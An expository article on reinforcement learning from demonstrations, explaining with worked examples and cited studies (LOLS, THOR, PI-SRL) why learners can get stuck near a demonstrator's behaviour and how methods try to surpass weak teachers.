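# How Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations Can Get Stuck Near the Demonstrator

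## How demonstrations guide reinforcement learning, and how they can hold it back

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulated machine or a real robot, and receives a numerical reward for its actions. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the total reward the agent collects over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find a policy whose average return is as high as possible.

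A reinforcement learning agent has to find good actions by trying them, which is called exploration. In a task that gives a reward only on success, a new agent may act at random for millions of steps without receiving one, and a robot may break something along the way. Demonstrations shorten the search by giving the agent a record of situations and actions to copy. The demonstrator may be a person, an existing program or another trained model. The simplest way to copy is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised training to adjust a policy until it reproduces the demonstrator's actions. Cloning doesn't use rewards, so it can't distinguish the demonstrator's good actions from the bad ones. The quality of the teacher heavily limits any learner that depends on a fixed set of demonstrations, according to *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014).

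In demonstration-anchored reinforcement learning, the agent learns from reward, while demonstrations set its starting policy, its objective or the limits of its exploration. Names in the literature vary, and the survey *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) criticizes the interchangeable use of "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstrations" for methods with different assumptions. The agent is meant to acquire the demonstrator's competence and then surpass it. It often does, but it may also settle on behaviour close to the demonstrator's when something better exists. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) described starting from suboptimal demonstrations and improving through reward as common practice, but added that clearly beating the demonstrator was often still difficult.

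Engineers had been programming assembly robots by demonstration for some twenty years when Schaal, in the 1996 conference paper *Learning From Demonstration*, asked how a demonstration could help an agent that also learns from reward. One test task was to balance a pendulum upright using a motor so weak that it first had to swing the pendulum back and forth. Schaal used five successful trials to pre-train different parts of the learner. With a pre-trained policy, the system could swing the pendulum up from the start, but it took as long as a learner without demonstrations to learn to keep it balanced. Schaal's explanation was that the value function, the learner's estimate of the return to expect from each situation, becomes accurate only through dense exploration, and a handful of successful trials includes too few situations.

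The same demonstrations helped far more when the learner used them to model how the pendulum moves. It ran five simulated trials after every real one and achieved a stable swing-up within two or three trials. When a real robot arm learned to balance a pole, a 30-second human demonstration reduced the number of trials needed from 10–20 to one.

### Four ways of anchoring

Demonstrations most often influence reinforcement learning through the starting policy. Engineers train a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then train it further with reinforcement learning. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as standard practice from robotics to language. Once reward-based training begins, nothing constrains the learner to match the demonstrations. They still influence it because the starting policy determines which actions it tries, and therefore what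 it learns.

Demonstrations influence learning for longer when they are stored as data. Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they repeatedly draw examples to update their value estimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that early methods either placed demonstrations in this buffer or used them for pre-training. A buffer that contains successful runs lets the learner estimate the value of good actions long before it has succeeded on its own. The buffer holds no evidence about actions that neither the demonstrator nor the learner has taken, so the learner can only extrapolate their values.

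An imitation penalty changes the objective. The learner maximises return minus β times a measure of its difference from a reference policy, a fixed policy that engineers often clone from the demonstrations. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For a single choice, it is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)], where π(a) is the learner's probability for the action and π₀(a) is the reference policy's. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the learner favours actions that are rare under the reference. It is infinite if the learner ever takes an action to which the reference gives probability zero. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes the effect as a pull towards the reference that still leaves the agent room to improve on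 it.

Designers can also limit exploration. In *Constrained-Space Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Complex Tasks* (2020), a robot learns only inside a region whose width depends on how much the human demonstrations vary, which shortens the search. Safety is another reason for such limits, since behaviour close to a competent teacher's is less likely to damage the machine. But if the best policy lies outside the region, no amount of training inside it will reach that policy. Jing and colleagues therefore require their learner to stay within a certain distance of the demonstrations but increase that distance by a fixed fraction each round. Within that distance, reward alone guides the learner.

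### A true local optimum

People often say that an agent has reached a local optimum when it stops improving near its demonstrator, but they use the phrase for three different failures, and a fix for one may not help with another. The agent may be at a true local optimum, where no small change improves its policy although a distant policy is better. It may have correctly found a shifted optimum, which is the best policy under an objective that includes an imitation term but not under reward alone. Or it may never have sampled the better behaviour.

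A small example shows the true local optimum. A machine has two controls, each with positions A and B, and the agent sets both at once. Both in A, the demonstrator's setting, pay 0.6. Both in B pay 1. A mixture pays nothing. Suppose the policy sets each control to B independently with the same probability p. The average return is then

R(p) = 0.6(1 − p)² + p²

and its slope is 3.2p − 1.2, which is negative below p = 0.375 and positive above it. Most policy learning is some form of gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the policy a little in the direction in which return rises. From any start below 0.375 it moves towards A, and from any start above 0.375 towards B.

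A learner cloned from a demonstrator who nearly always chooses A might start at p = 0.05. Its return there is 0.544, and training raises it to 0.6, with both controls at A. A learner that starts at p = 0.5, equally likely to choose A or B for each control, earns 0.4 at first but reaches a return of 1, with both controls at B. Someone who compared the two after a few updates would have picked the cloned learner, even though it ends with the lower return.

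The agent gets trapped because it chooses the two settings independently. If it chooses B for each with probability p, it plays the better pair, BB, with probability p². At p = 0.01, that is once in 10,000 tries, while it plays a worthless mixture of A and B about once in 50. Raising p from zero therefore lowers the return at first. If the policy instead chose the pair as a unit, playing BB with probability p and AA otherwise, the return would be 0.6 + 0.4p, so any increase in p would raise it.

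DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, study the same mechanism over time. In their number-matching game, two agents, each aware only of its own number, earn 3 per step when both choose 0 and 10 when both choose 1, and each loses 5 when it switches. The discounted return is 24.2 if both choose 0 forever and 95.8 if both choose 1, yet ordinary gradient ascent cannot leave the poorer arrangement. The ordinary gradient measures the effect of changing behaviour for one step and then returning to the old behaviour, so the switching penalty outweighs the gain. Their alternative samples a complete plan for both agents and follows it for several steps. Three steps are enough to make choosing 1 look better. Following the plan for longer helps more, but the gradient takes progressively more computation.

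A single agent can run into the same problem. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two locations, left and right. Staying left carries a penalty of 1 per period, staying right carries none, and moving carries a penalty of 2. The policy has one adjustable number, the probability of choosing right, which is the same in both locations. Always choosing right is best if future penalties are weighted heavily enough, but a learner that starts with a low probability of choosing right gradually learns to always choose left.

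Bhandari and Russo also prove that such traps cannot occur if the agent faces finitely many situations, can choose its action probabilities freely in each, and starts its runs from a wide enough spread of situations. Under these conditions, every point where exact gradient ascent can stop is a global optimum. True local optima therefore come from restricted policies or narrow experience. Practical systems often have both, because a neural network shares its parameters across situations and training runs tend to start in a few places.

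An agent can also look stuck when it is only learning slowly. Many policies store one adjustable score per action and convert the scores to probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. Under gradient ascent, each score changes in proportion to the action's current probability, so the score of a better but rare action barely changes. For example, an agent might face a single choice between an action with a reward of 0.6 and one with a reward of 1. With exact gradients and a step size of one, it needs roughly 140 steps to raise the better action's probability from 1% to 50%. Starting from 0.01%, it needs about 12,500 steps.

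Learning can be slower with three actions than with two. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example in which the best, second-best and worst actions start with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The learner first moves towards the second-best action and stays there for more than 7,000 steps. If the 1% and 5% are swapped, it gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain the delay as self-trapping. Bad actions lower the average reward, so the action the policy currently favours looks good by comparison and training reinforces it. Their remedy suppresses updates from actions that are both rare and worse than average. It provably removes the trap when each situation has its own scores. They found a counterexample with shared parameters, but in a test with a small neural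 network the method still recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary gradient ascent. Self-trapping matters for cloning because a clone trained on consistent demonstrations also starts out nearly certain of one action.

### A shifted optimum

An imitation penalty can hold a learner back even when there is no trap anywhere. Take the single choice again: the demonstrated action pays 0.6 and the alternative pays 1. Under reward alone, every increase in the alternative's probability helps. Now add a KL penalty towards a reference policy that chooses the demonstrated action 99% of the time and the alternative 1%. The learner maximises

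J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where r(a) is the reward of action a. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches it with algebra alone. Define a candidate policy

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log[π*(a)/π₀(a)] + β log Z. Put this in place of r(a) in the objective, and everything collapses to

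J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the learner. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the unique best policy. Its probabilities are proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. Dymetman traces how control theorists and, later, researchers fine-tuning language models arrived at it independently.

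In the example, the penalised optimum multiplies the alternative's odds under the reference, 1 to 99, by exp(0.4/β).

| β | Factor exp(0.4/β) | Probability of the alternative | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 36% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 97% | 0.99 |

At β = 0.2, a perfectly trained learner takes the inferior action 93% of the time. A better optimiser, more data or a different starting point will not change that, because the objective has a single maximum and the learner has already reached it. Doing well on the penalised objective does not guarantee doing well on reward. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) makes this point about learning speed, noting that an algorithm with excellent guarantees under the penalised measure may fall short of the best possible under the ordinary one.

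Whether the shift matters depends on the demonstrator. Jing and colleagues prove that when the expert is optimal, the same policy is optimal for both the reward term and the imitation term. When the expert is imperfect, the two optima can differ, and under conditions they specify, the penalised learner ends strictly below the best attainable return. They conclude that the penalty helps early in training and misleads the learner later. This is the argument for annealing, which here means lowering β as training goes on.

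However, lowering β has limits, because the formula multiplies by the reference probability. If the reference gave the alternative 0.01% instead of 1%, its probability at β = 0.05 would drop from 97% to 23%. At a reference probability of zero, the alternative never appears, however high its reward or small β becomes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that as β approaches zero, the penalised problem becomes ordinary optimisation over only the actions to which the reference gives nonzero probability.

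Tasks with many steps are harder than the single choice suggests. Suppose the policy must choose the alternative ten times in a row to earn the reward of 1, and every other sequence earns 0.6. The reference produces the winning sequence with probability 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10²⁰. The factor of 2,981 was enough to decide the single choice, but it is far too small to offset odds this low. A penalty that looks mild at each step can therefore rule out a long plan whose reward comes only at the end.

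### Better behaviour that is never sampled

That sequence raises a difficulty even without a penalty, because the learner gets rewards only for what it has tried. A learner that takes the alternative 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never trying it in 100 attempts. But if the higher reward requires ten such choices in a row, the learner will not find it in any realistic amount of training. The difficulty therefore depends on coverage, the probability that a starting or reference policy gives to good behaviour.

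Poor coverage can also produce a true local optimum, so the failures overlap. DeWeese and Qu place an agent in the middle of a row of seven squares. The left end gives a small reward, the right end gives a large one, and the two squares before the right end form a moat that carries a penalty. An agent that always walks left collects 7.29 in reward, while one that crosses the moat collects 140.67. Changing any single step of the always-left policy brings no improvement, because the agent would enter the moat, take the penalty and then turn back. The agent's policy is unrestricted, but it has no experience of the far side of the moat. If it sometimes began its runs there, it could learn from the reward to stay.

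Cloning easily creates such gaps. The simplest clone gives each action a probability equal to its share of the data, so an action absent from the data gets zero. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct tasks in which, with too few demonstrations, there is at least an even chance that every policy limited to the clone's actions falls short of the demonstrator. For a shortfall of 0.001 in return, fewer than 50 demonstrations is too few. Further practice with the clone does not help, because it never tries the action that would distinguish the tasks.

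Adding random actions everywhere fills the gaps in the clone's choices but worsens performance where the clone was right. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead widen the policy where data are scarce. Their estimate adds one imaginary observation of every action, so the probability of an action becomes (times seen + 1) / (visits to the situation + number of actions). If there are two actions and the demonstrator chose A on all ten visits, the clone gives B a probability of zero and the wider estimate gives it 1 in 12. After 1,000 such visits, the wider estimate gives B 1 in 1,002. Mixing some of this estimate into the clone keeps the clone's performance guarantee and ensures that the learner samples every action the demonstrator might take. On a simulated lifting task, they tested a method that made 1,000 practice runs and then chose the most promising of several sampled actions. It succeeded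 74% of the time when it started from the wider policy and 59% when it started from the ordinary clone.

However, the guarantee applies only to the demonstrator's own actions. An action better than anything the demonstrator does gets a share of the remaining probability, which shrinks as consistent demonstrations accumulate. More data from the same demonstrator therefore makes the imitation more accurate but slows the search for better actions.

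### When demonstrator and learner already act alike

In one respect, demonstrations are least useful when the demonstrator behaves much as the learner already does. Cloning works by raising the probability of demonstrated actions that the learner takes too rarely. If the learner and the demonstrator both choose A 99% of the time, the adjustments cancel on average. An imitation penalty is also at its minimum of zero, where it is flat, so it doesn't push the learner in any direction.

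A KL penalty can still do harm, because it grows as soon as the learner moves away from the reference. In the two-control machine, a learner that starts at p = 0.5 reaches B under reward alone. If the reference sets each control to B 5% of the time, the reward slope at p = 0.5 is +0.4, and the penalty's slope is 5.9 times β in the opposite direction. Any β above about 0.07 therefore pushes the learner back towards A, and at β = 0.1 it ends with both controls at A in practically every run. The penalty would also push back a learner that usually chose A but reached p = 0.5 through lucky exploration.

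Starting out similar to the demonstrator is not enough to trap a learner, however. In the single choice with β = 0.2, a learner that starts exactly at the reference, with 1% on the alternative, moves away from it because the reward slope is 0.4 and the first small step incurs almost no penalty. It stops at 7%, as does a learner that starts at 50%, because the endpoint depends on the reference and β, not on the learner's initial resemblance to the demonstrator. In the two-control machine without a penalty, a learner at p = 0.05 goes to A whether or not anyone demonstrates A. With a like-minded demonstrator, it misses a chance to reach B, since a demonstrator who chose B would only have to bring it past p = 0.375 for reward to move it the rest of the way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (2016) combines reinforcement learning with demonstrations by expert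 teleoperation so that a robot hand can get past local optima in which random exploration would leave it.

Similar demonstrations can also narrow the learner when there are few of them. If a demonstrator takes an alternative action 1% of the time, a sample of 100 actions has a 37% chance of omitting it. A clone trained to fit such a sample exactly loses an option that the learner had before. Demonstrations drawn from the learner's own successes have a related bias towards what the learner is already likely to do. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) derive this bias mathematically and observe it in language models.

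However, demonstrators who are close to the learner in how they act have a practical advantage, because the learner can copy them. Schaal's robot arm had a human teacher, whose pole balancing depended on internal states that no camera could record, and the arm's vision lagged by about 120 milliseconds. A policy inferred from the human's movements could easily fail to keep the pole up. Schaal therefore had the robot learn a model of how the pole moves from the demonstration, then used that model to compute a balancing policy for the robot.

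## A parser trained by a weak teacher: what can be guaranteed

A dependency parser is a program that works out a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. Many parsers read from left to right and build these links one decision at a time, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. During training, a reference policy can act as the teacher by proposing an action at each step. Researchers can make this teacher as good or as bad as they like and score the learner against hand-annotated sentences, so parsing is convenient for measuring how much a learner can outperform its demonstrator.

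Earlier methods of this kind guaranteed only that the learner would do almost as well as the reference. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* that this guarantee is of little use when the reference is poor. For example, if a website already has a rule-based system for laying out its landing page, its owner gains nothing from a learner that only matches the rules. Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), can improve on a weak reference.

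### How LOLS learns

LOLS goes through the training sentences one at a time. For each decision in a sentence, it takes four steps:

1. It follows the current learned policy from the start of the sentence to that decision.
2. It tries every action available there.
3. After each action, it finishes the parse with the reference policy with probability α, and otherwise with the learned policy.
4. It compares the finished parses with the correct one. The cost of an action is the error it led to, minus the error of the best action tried.

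A classifier then updates the policy using these costs, so the policy learns how much each mistake matters as well as which action was best. The final policy follows one policy chosen at random from all those produced during training.

The algorithm depends on which policy makes the choices leading up to a decision and which one finishes the parse. If the reference makes the earlier choices, the learner never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Chang and colleagues give an example with two decisions, in which the reference opens with action a but could also finish perfectly after action b. When the reference always finishes, both openings lead to no errors, so the learner may open with b. It hasn't been trained on the decision that follows b, and it gets that decision wrong half the time.

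If a weak reference does all the finishing, the costs reflect what the reference would do next and not what the learner would do. Another of their examples works like this, with illustrative numbers for the final loss:

| Opening | Finish with c | Finish with d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| b | 1.1 | 0 |

The learner can't tell the two openings apart afterwards, so it must finish both in the same way. The reference always finishes with c, which gives a loss of 1.0 after a and 1.1 after b. The learner therefore opens with a, then learns to finish with d, for a loss of 0.9, although changing only its opening to b would reduce the loss to zero. If the learned policy finishes half the time and the reference the other half, the average loss is 0.95 for a and 0.55 for b, so the learner switches to b.

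The learned policy could also do both jobs. That avoids these two failures but doesn't use the reference, so the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which good behaviour is hard to find.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee compares the learned policy with the reference and with its own one-step deviations. A one-step deviation changes the policy's choice at only one decision. Chang and colleagues call a policy locally optimal if no such change improves it.

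Let L(π) be the expected loss of the policy π that LOLS returns, and T the number of decisions. Let Dₜ(π) be the lowest expected loss available by using another policy from the learner's class at decision t, while following π before and after. Then

α[L(π) − L(reference)] + (1 − α) Σₜ [L(π) − Dₜ(π)] ≤ Tδ

The first bracket is the learner's shortfall against the reference, and the sum is how much the learner could still gain from single changes. The term δ is the average extra cost per decision during training, compared with a benchmark that can choose one action when the reference finishes and another when the learner does. More training reduces δ, but not always to zero. Suppose action x costs 0 when the reference finishes and 1 when the learner does, and action y costs the reverse. With α = 0.5, each action costs 0.5 on average, while the benchmark costs 0 because it chooses x in the first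 case and y in the second.

The theorem holds no matter how bad the reference is, but it bounds only the weighted sum. Suppose δ is zero and α is 0.5. If the learner's loss is 0.2 below the reference's, single changes could still improve it by a total of 0.2. The learner therefore either does about as well as the reference and is nearly locally optimal, or does substantially better than the reference.

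Local optimality is a weak standard, as the two-control machine shows. With both controls at A, moving either one to B loses the whole return, so this policy passes the one-step test. It would still pass if setting both controls to B returned 100 instead of 1. If the reference also chooses A for both, LOLS will keep this policy, since switching a control to B gives a lower return whichever policy completes the run. Both terms in the guarantee are then zero, and the inequality holds exactly.

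Even a local optimum can take a very long time to reach. Chang and colleagues describe a policy as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per decision, and consider algorithms that change one digit at a time. They design losses that force every such algorithm along a winding path. With three decisions, the path is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. With T decisions, the number of updates grows in proportion to 2ᵀ, so each extra decision roughly doubles it. The proof depends on these specially designed losses and does not apply to a loss that simply counts wrong labels.

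### Parsing with good and bad teachers

Chang and colleagues tested the combinations on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English. Their parser chose among three actions and was scored by the percentage of words it linked to the correct parent. The optimal reference always led to the best parse still reachable. The suboptimal one, previously the default, chose well when the right action was obvious and otherwise picked an arbitrary legal action. The bad one always picked arbitrarily. In the mixture, each policy had an even chance of completing the parse.

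| Policy that reaches the decision | Policy that finishes | Optimal reference | Suboptimal reference | Bad reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Reference | Mixture | 89.7 | 87.2 | 65.4 |
| Reference | Learned | 88.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| Learned | Reference | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Learned | Mixture (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Learned | Learned | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

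LOLS scored 1.1 points lower with the bad reference than with the optimal one. The drop was 14.9 points for the learner that always used the reference to finish parses. The scores in the last row should not depend on the reference, yet they vary by 0.7 points, so differences smaller than a point may mean little. With the bad reference, LOLS scored 1.9 points higher than the learner that ignored the reference, but one score per setting is weak evidence that arbitrary advice helps.

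Parsing suits LOLS better than the two-control machine does because the score counts words separately, so correcting one link often helps even when others are still wrong. Mixing can lower accuracy when the teacher is optimal. On part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, LOLS reached 94.13% accuracy, against 95.61% when the optimal reference completed every sequence.

### Planning past the teacher's estimate

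LOLS tries one new action and then hands over to an existing policy. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, let the learner change several actions in a row. Their method, THOR, uses an estimate V̂ of the total future cost from each state if the teacher took over there. The learner looks for the policy that minimises

(discounted cost of the next k steps) + γᵏ V̂(state reached)

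where γ is the discount factor. With k = 1, this is the approach of AggreVaTe, an earlier algorithm that LOLS closely resembles when the reference does all the finishing. With no limit on k, it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

THOR needs the teacher's estimate of future cost but not its actions. Sun and colleagues measure the error in that estimate, ε, against the best policy's future cost, so a weak teacher's estimate can have a large error even if it predicts the teacher's own future cost perfectly.

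They show what can go wrong at k = 1 with two rows of states. Each step in the top row is free, each step in the bottom row costs 1, and the learner can choose either row for its next step. The estimate is slightly above 0.5 for the top row and slightly below 0.5 for the bottom one, so a one-step learner always chooses the bottom. At γ = 0.9 its total cost is 9, when it could have been zero. A learner that looks two steps ahead and replans at every step counts the real cost of entering the bottom row, which outweighs the small gap between the two estimates, so it stays in the top row.

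Sun and colleagues prove that the best k-step policy is at most 2γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ) worse than the optimal policy. At γ = 0.9, this bound is 18ε for one step, 2.9ε for five and 1.1ε for ten.

Suppose the agent in the two-control machine sets one control after the other, and its teacher always chooses A. If the first control is set to B, the teacher's estimate of the return is zero, so a one-step learner sets it to A. A two-step learner compares complete pairs of settings and chooses B for both controls. If the reward came only after ten departures from the teacher's choices, the learner would have to look ten steps ahead.

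However, the theorem assumes the learner finds the best k-step policy. In practice, THOR follows a gradient, which can still lead to A when the agent chooses the two settings independently. Looking further ahead corrects for the teacher's estimate but does not remove local optima from the search.

A longer horizon also makes learning harder, because the results of an action vary more from run to run and the learner has to connect losses with actions further in the past. When the learner plans with its own model of the environment, *Look Before Leap* (2025) finds that planning over more steps makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the value estimate but more sensitive to errors in the model. Longer planning helps when the value estimate is less reliable than the model.

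Sun and colleagues tested THOR on simulated control tasks, averaging 25 runs per setting. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, recorded its behaviour and fitted the value estimate to those recordings. On four tasks with continuous movements, including a hopping robot and a swimming one, the one-step learner made very little progress. Good results required a k of roughly 20–30% of the full task length. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing itself up within 200 steps, horizons of 50 and 100 steps clearly beat both the one-step learner and TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Because the teacher was a fully trained policy and much of the error came from fitting the estimate to limited data, these tests give better evidence about poor estimates than about poor teachers.

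### Stronger guarantees and their conditions

Later work raised the standard that a learner is guaranteed to meet. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) considers several weak teachers, who may be good in different situations. Its benchmark in each state is the value of the teacher who would do best from there. In one example, two teachers have the same poor return, but switching between them is optimal. The paper's algorithm, MAMBA, performs at least as well as this benchmark, apart from errors due to limited data, inaccurate value estimates and the limits of the policy class.

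MAMBA also has a setting, λ, that ranges from one-step improvement at 0 to full reinforcement learning at 1. On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the one-step version soon surpassed its single teacher but stopped short of the best possible score. Setting λ to 0.9 gave a higher return, while 0.5 did worst of the values tested. Adding strictly weaker teachers also helped, but less on more complex tasks, where the learner had to estimate more value functions from the same amount of experience.

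In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner and a suboptimal expert take turns within each run. The method trains the expert's share of control together with the policy instead of fixing it in advance, and the share falls to zero as the learner improves.

A teacher's own return is a poor measure of how useful its value estimate will be. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, prove that adding the same amount to every state's estimate does not affect learning, because only the differences between states matter. For example, in a row of ten states, the best policy always moves right, through a step that carries a penalty. A short-sighted policy earns more from the starting point than random movement does, but the random policy's values are the better guide because they follow the same trend as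 the optimal ones. The method relies less on the estimate as training goes on, which removes the bias in the objective, but the search can still get stuck at a local maximum. The method learned faster on most of the simulated robots they tested, though they thought it might have reached a worse local maximum on the swimming robot.

Local improvement can also reach the best policy overall if the learner practises in the right states. Suppose the learner in the two-control machine can see the first setting before it chooses the second. If some runs start with the first control at B, it learns to match the second control to the first. Setting the first control to A then yields 0.6 and setting it to B yields 1, so it chooses B. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming works backwards like this, from the last decision to the first. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) gives two conditions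 under which the algorithm comes close to the best policy with a manageable amount of data. The starting states must cover those that good policies visit, and the learner's policy class must always contain a policy that makes the best immediate choice in every state, given how the learner will act afterwards. If the class merely contains an optimal policy, the data required can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

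The teacher's own states are not always the right places for a learner to start. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot fully copy their teacher, such as a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get itself there. It shows that such learners benefit from added starting states that come from policies they could carry out.

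Even a perfect teacher may be of little use to such a learner. Li constructs a task in which the teacher knows the correct final action in each of an enormous number of situations, so it can recover from almost any sequence of early actions and rates all the early actions as equally good. The learner's policies cannot store all those final actions, so the learner needs one particular early sequence that leads to the reward without them. The teacher's ratings contain almost no information about that sequence, and the number of queries needed to find it can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

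## A parking controller that explores only near its teacher

A parser that tries a bad action wastes only computing time, but a car or a helicopter may crash. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, by Javier García and Fernando Fernández, presents PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), an algorithm for tasks where exploration can cause accidents. It starts from a teacher whose behaviour is safe but far from optimal, and looks for improvements by making small random changes to that behaviour. The user sets σ, which controls the typical size of the changes. By varying σ, García and Fernández could measure how much return the agent loses by staying close to its teacher, and how many accidents it has when it goes further.

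In one test, a simulated car has to cross a walled area and get around an obstacle to enter a garage. The car moves at a constant speed, so the agent only steers. Twice a second, it chooses a number between −1 and 1 that sets the steering angle, up to about 45° either way. The reward is −0.1 for each step, −1 for a collision, which ends the trial, and up to 10 for parking, depending on how close the car is to the centre of the garage. Random disturbances to the steering make every trial different. The teacher, an automatic controller, never hits anything but takes the long way round the obstacle. Its total reward averages 4.75 per trial.

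### Cloning the teacher, then departing from it

PI-SRL stores its policy as a list of cases. Each case holds a situation (here the car's position and heading), the steering command to use there and an estimate of the expected return. The agent looks up the stored situation nearest to its current one. If the two are close enough, the current situation counts as known and the agent uses the stored command. If not, the teacher steers, and the agent stores the situation and the teacher's command as a new case. In the parking task, the agent kept at most 207 cases and dropped the least used ones to make room. After 40 to 50 trials, it rarely needed the teacher and had not hit anything.

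Copying recordings of the teacher can fail in harder tasks. For a simulated helicopter that had to hover in wind, the researchers first stored 100 of the teacher's flights, or 600,000 cases, and had the agent copy the nearest case at every moment. Small copying errors took the helicopter into situations missing from the recordings, and it kept crashing.

Once the clone works, the agent estimates the return from each stored situation by averaging over practice runs. It then starts to explore:

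1. In a known situation, it takes the stored command and adds a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown situation, the teacher steers until the car is back in a known one.
3. After the trial, the agent learns from it only if the total reward was higher than the best so far or within 5% of it.
4. In a trial that passes, the agent replaces a stored command with the varied one wherever r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation) is positive. It also stores the teacher's commands from unknown situations.

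Here r is the reward for the step, V is the estimated return and γ is the discount factor. The expression is positive when the step turned out better than estimated. Later noise varies the new command instead of the old one, so small improvements can add up. The agent may end up far from the teacher even though each trial departs only slightly from what it has stored.

### Noise, collisions and the short route

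The researchers ran 500 parking trials at each noise level and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The steering angles below follow from σ and the car's maximum angle.

| σ | Typical change in steering angle | Collisions in 500 trials | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | No better than the clone |
| 0.0009 | 0.04° | 0 | Slightly better than the clone |
| 0.09 | 4° | 78.8 | 3,053.37 |
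| 0.9 | 40° | Many more | Lower than at 0.09 |

At 4.75 per trial, the teacher would collect 2,375 in 500 trials. With σ = 0.09, the agent therefore earned 29% more than its teacher, but about one trial in six ended in a collision.

At this noise level the car changed its route completely. At trial 0 it drove around the upper side of the obstacle, as the teacher did. By trial 50 it still took the upper side, but on a shorter path closer to the obstacle. By trial 100 it had found an even shorter path along the lower side, and the agent's cases covered both routes. By trial 200 the agent had kept only the cases for the lower route.

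With σ = 0.0009, return stayed near the teacher's level throughout. Changing a stored command by 0.1 would take more than a hundred typical changes in the same direction. The steering disturbances, with a standard deviation of 0.1, were about a hundred times larger than the agent's own variations, which probably made it hard to tell which variations helped. A shorter version of the agent's route was available, and the agent with more noise found it within 50 trials, so the low-noise agent was not at a true local optimum, but it hardly ever tried anything different enough to improve its return.

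Switching from the upper to the lower route is harder because every path between the two hits the obstacle. An agent that could only adjust its path slightly would shorten the upper route until it just cleared the obstacle, then get stuck at that local optimum. To find the lower route, it has to steer the car below the obstacle within a single trial. Larger steering changes can add up to such a path, but they also cause collisions, especially once the agent has learned to drive close to the obstacle.

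With σ = 0, the agent repeats its stored commands exactly. The disturbances still vary the car's path, but they can't replace exploration, because even when one produces a better turn, the agent stores only the command it gave. The researchers checked this by tripling the disturbances while keeping σ at 0. The car often strayed into unknown situations, where the teacher took over, and storing the teacher's commands there raised the return slightly. But the car kept hitting the wall, and the agent had no source of commands better than the teacher's.

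Raising σ to 0.9 makes the steering close to random, since the control range runs only from −1 to 1. Trials that end in a collision score far below the best so far, so the agent discards them and has less to learn from. The researchers also measured return while the agent was exploring, so part of the drop may come from the random steering rather than a worse stored policy.

They recommend starting with a very small σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage becomes too great. They also suggest adjusting σ automatically, adding more noise when the known situations are far from danger and less when they are close.

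### When better behaviour is also safer

Parking is hard for a cautious agent because the better routes pass closer to the obstacle. By contrast, when PI-SRL learned to balance a pole on a cart, improving also meant moving away from danger, because the reward was highest with the pole upright and the cart in the middle of its track. With high noise, it failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000, so its failure rate fell by more than half.

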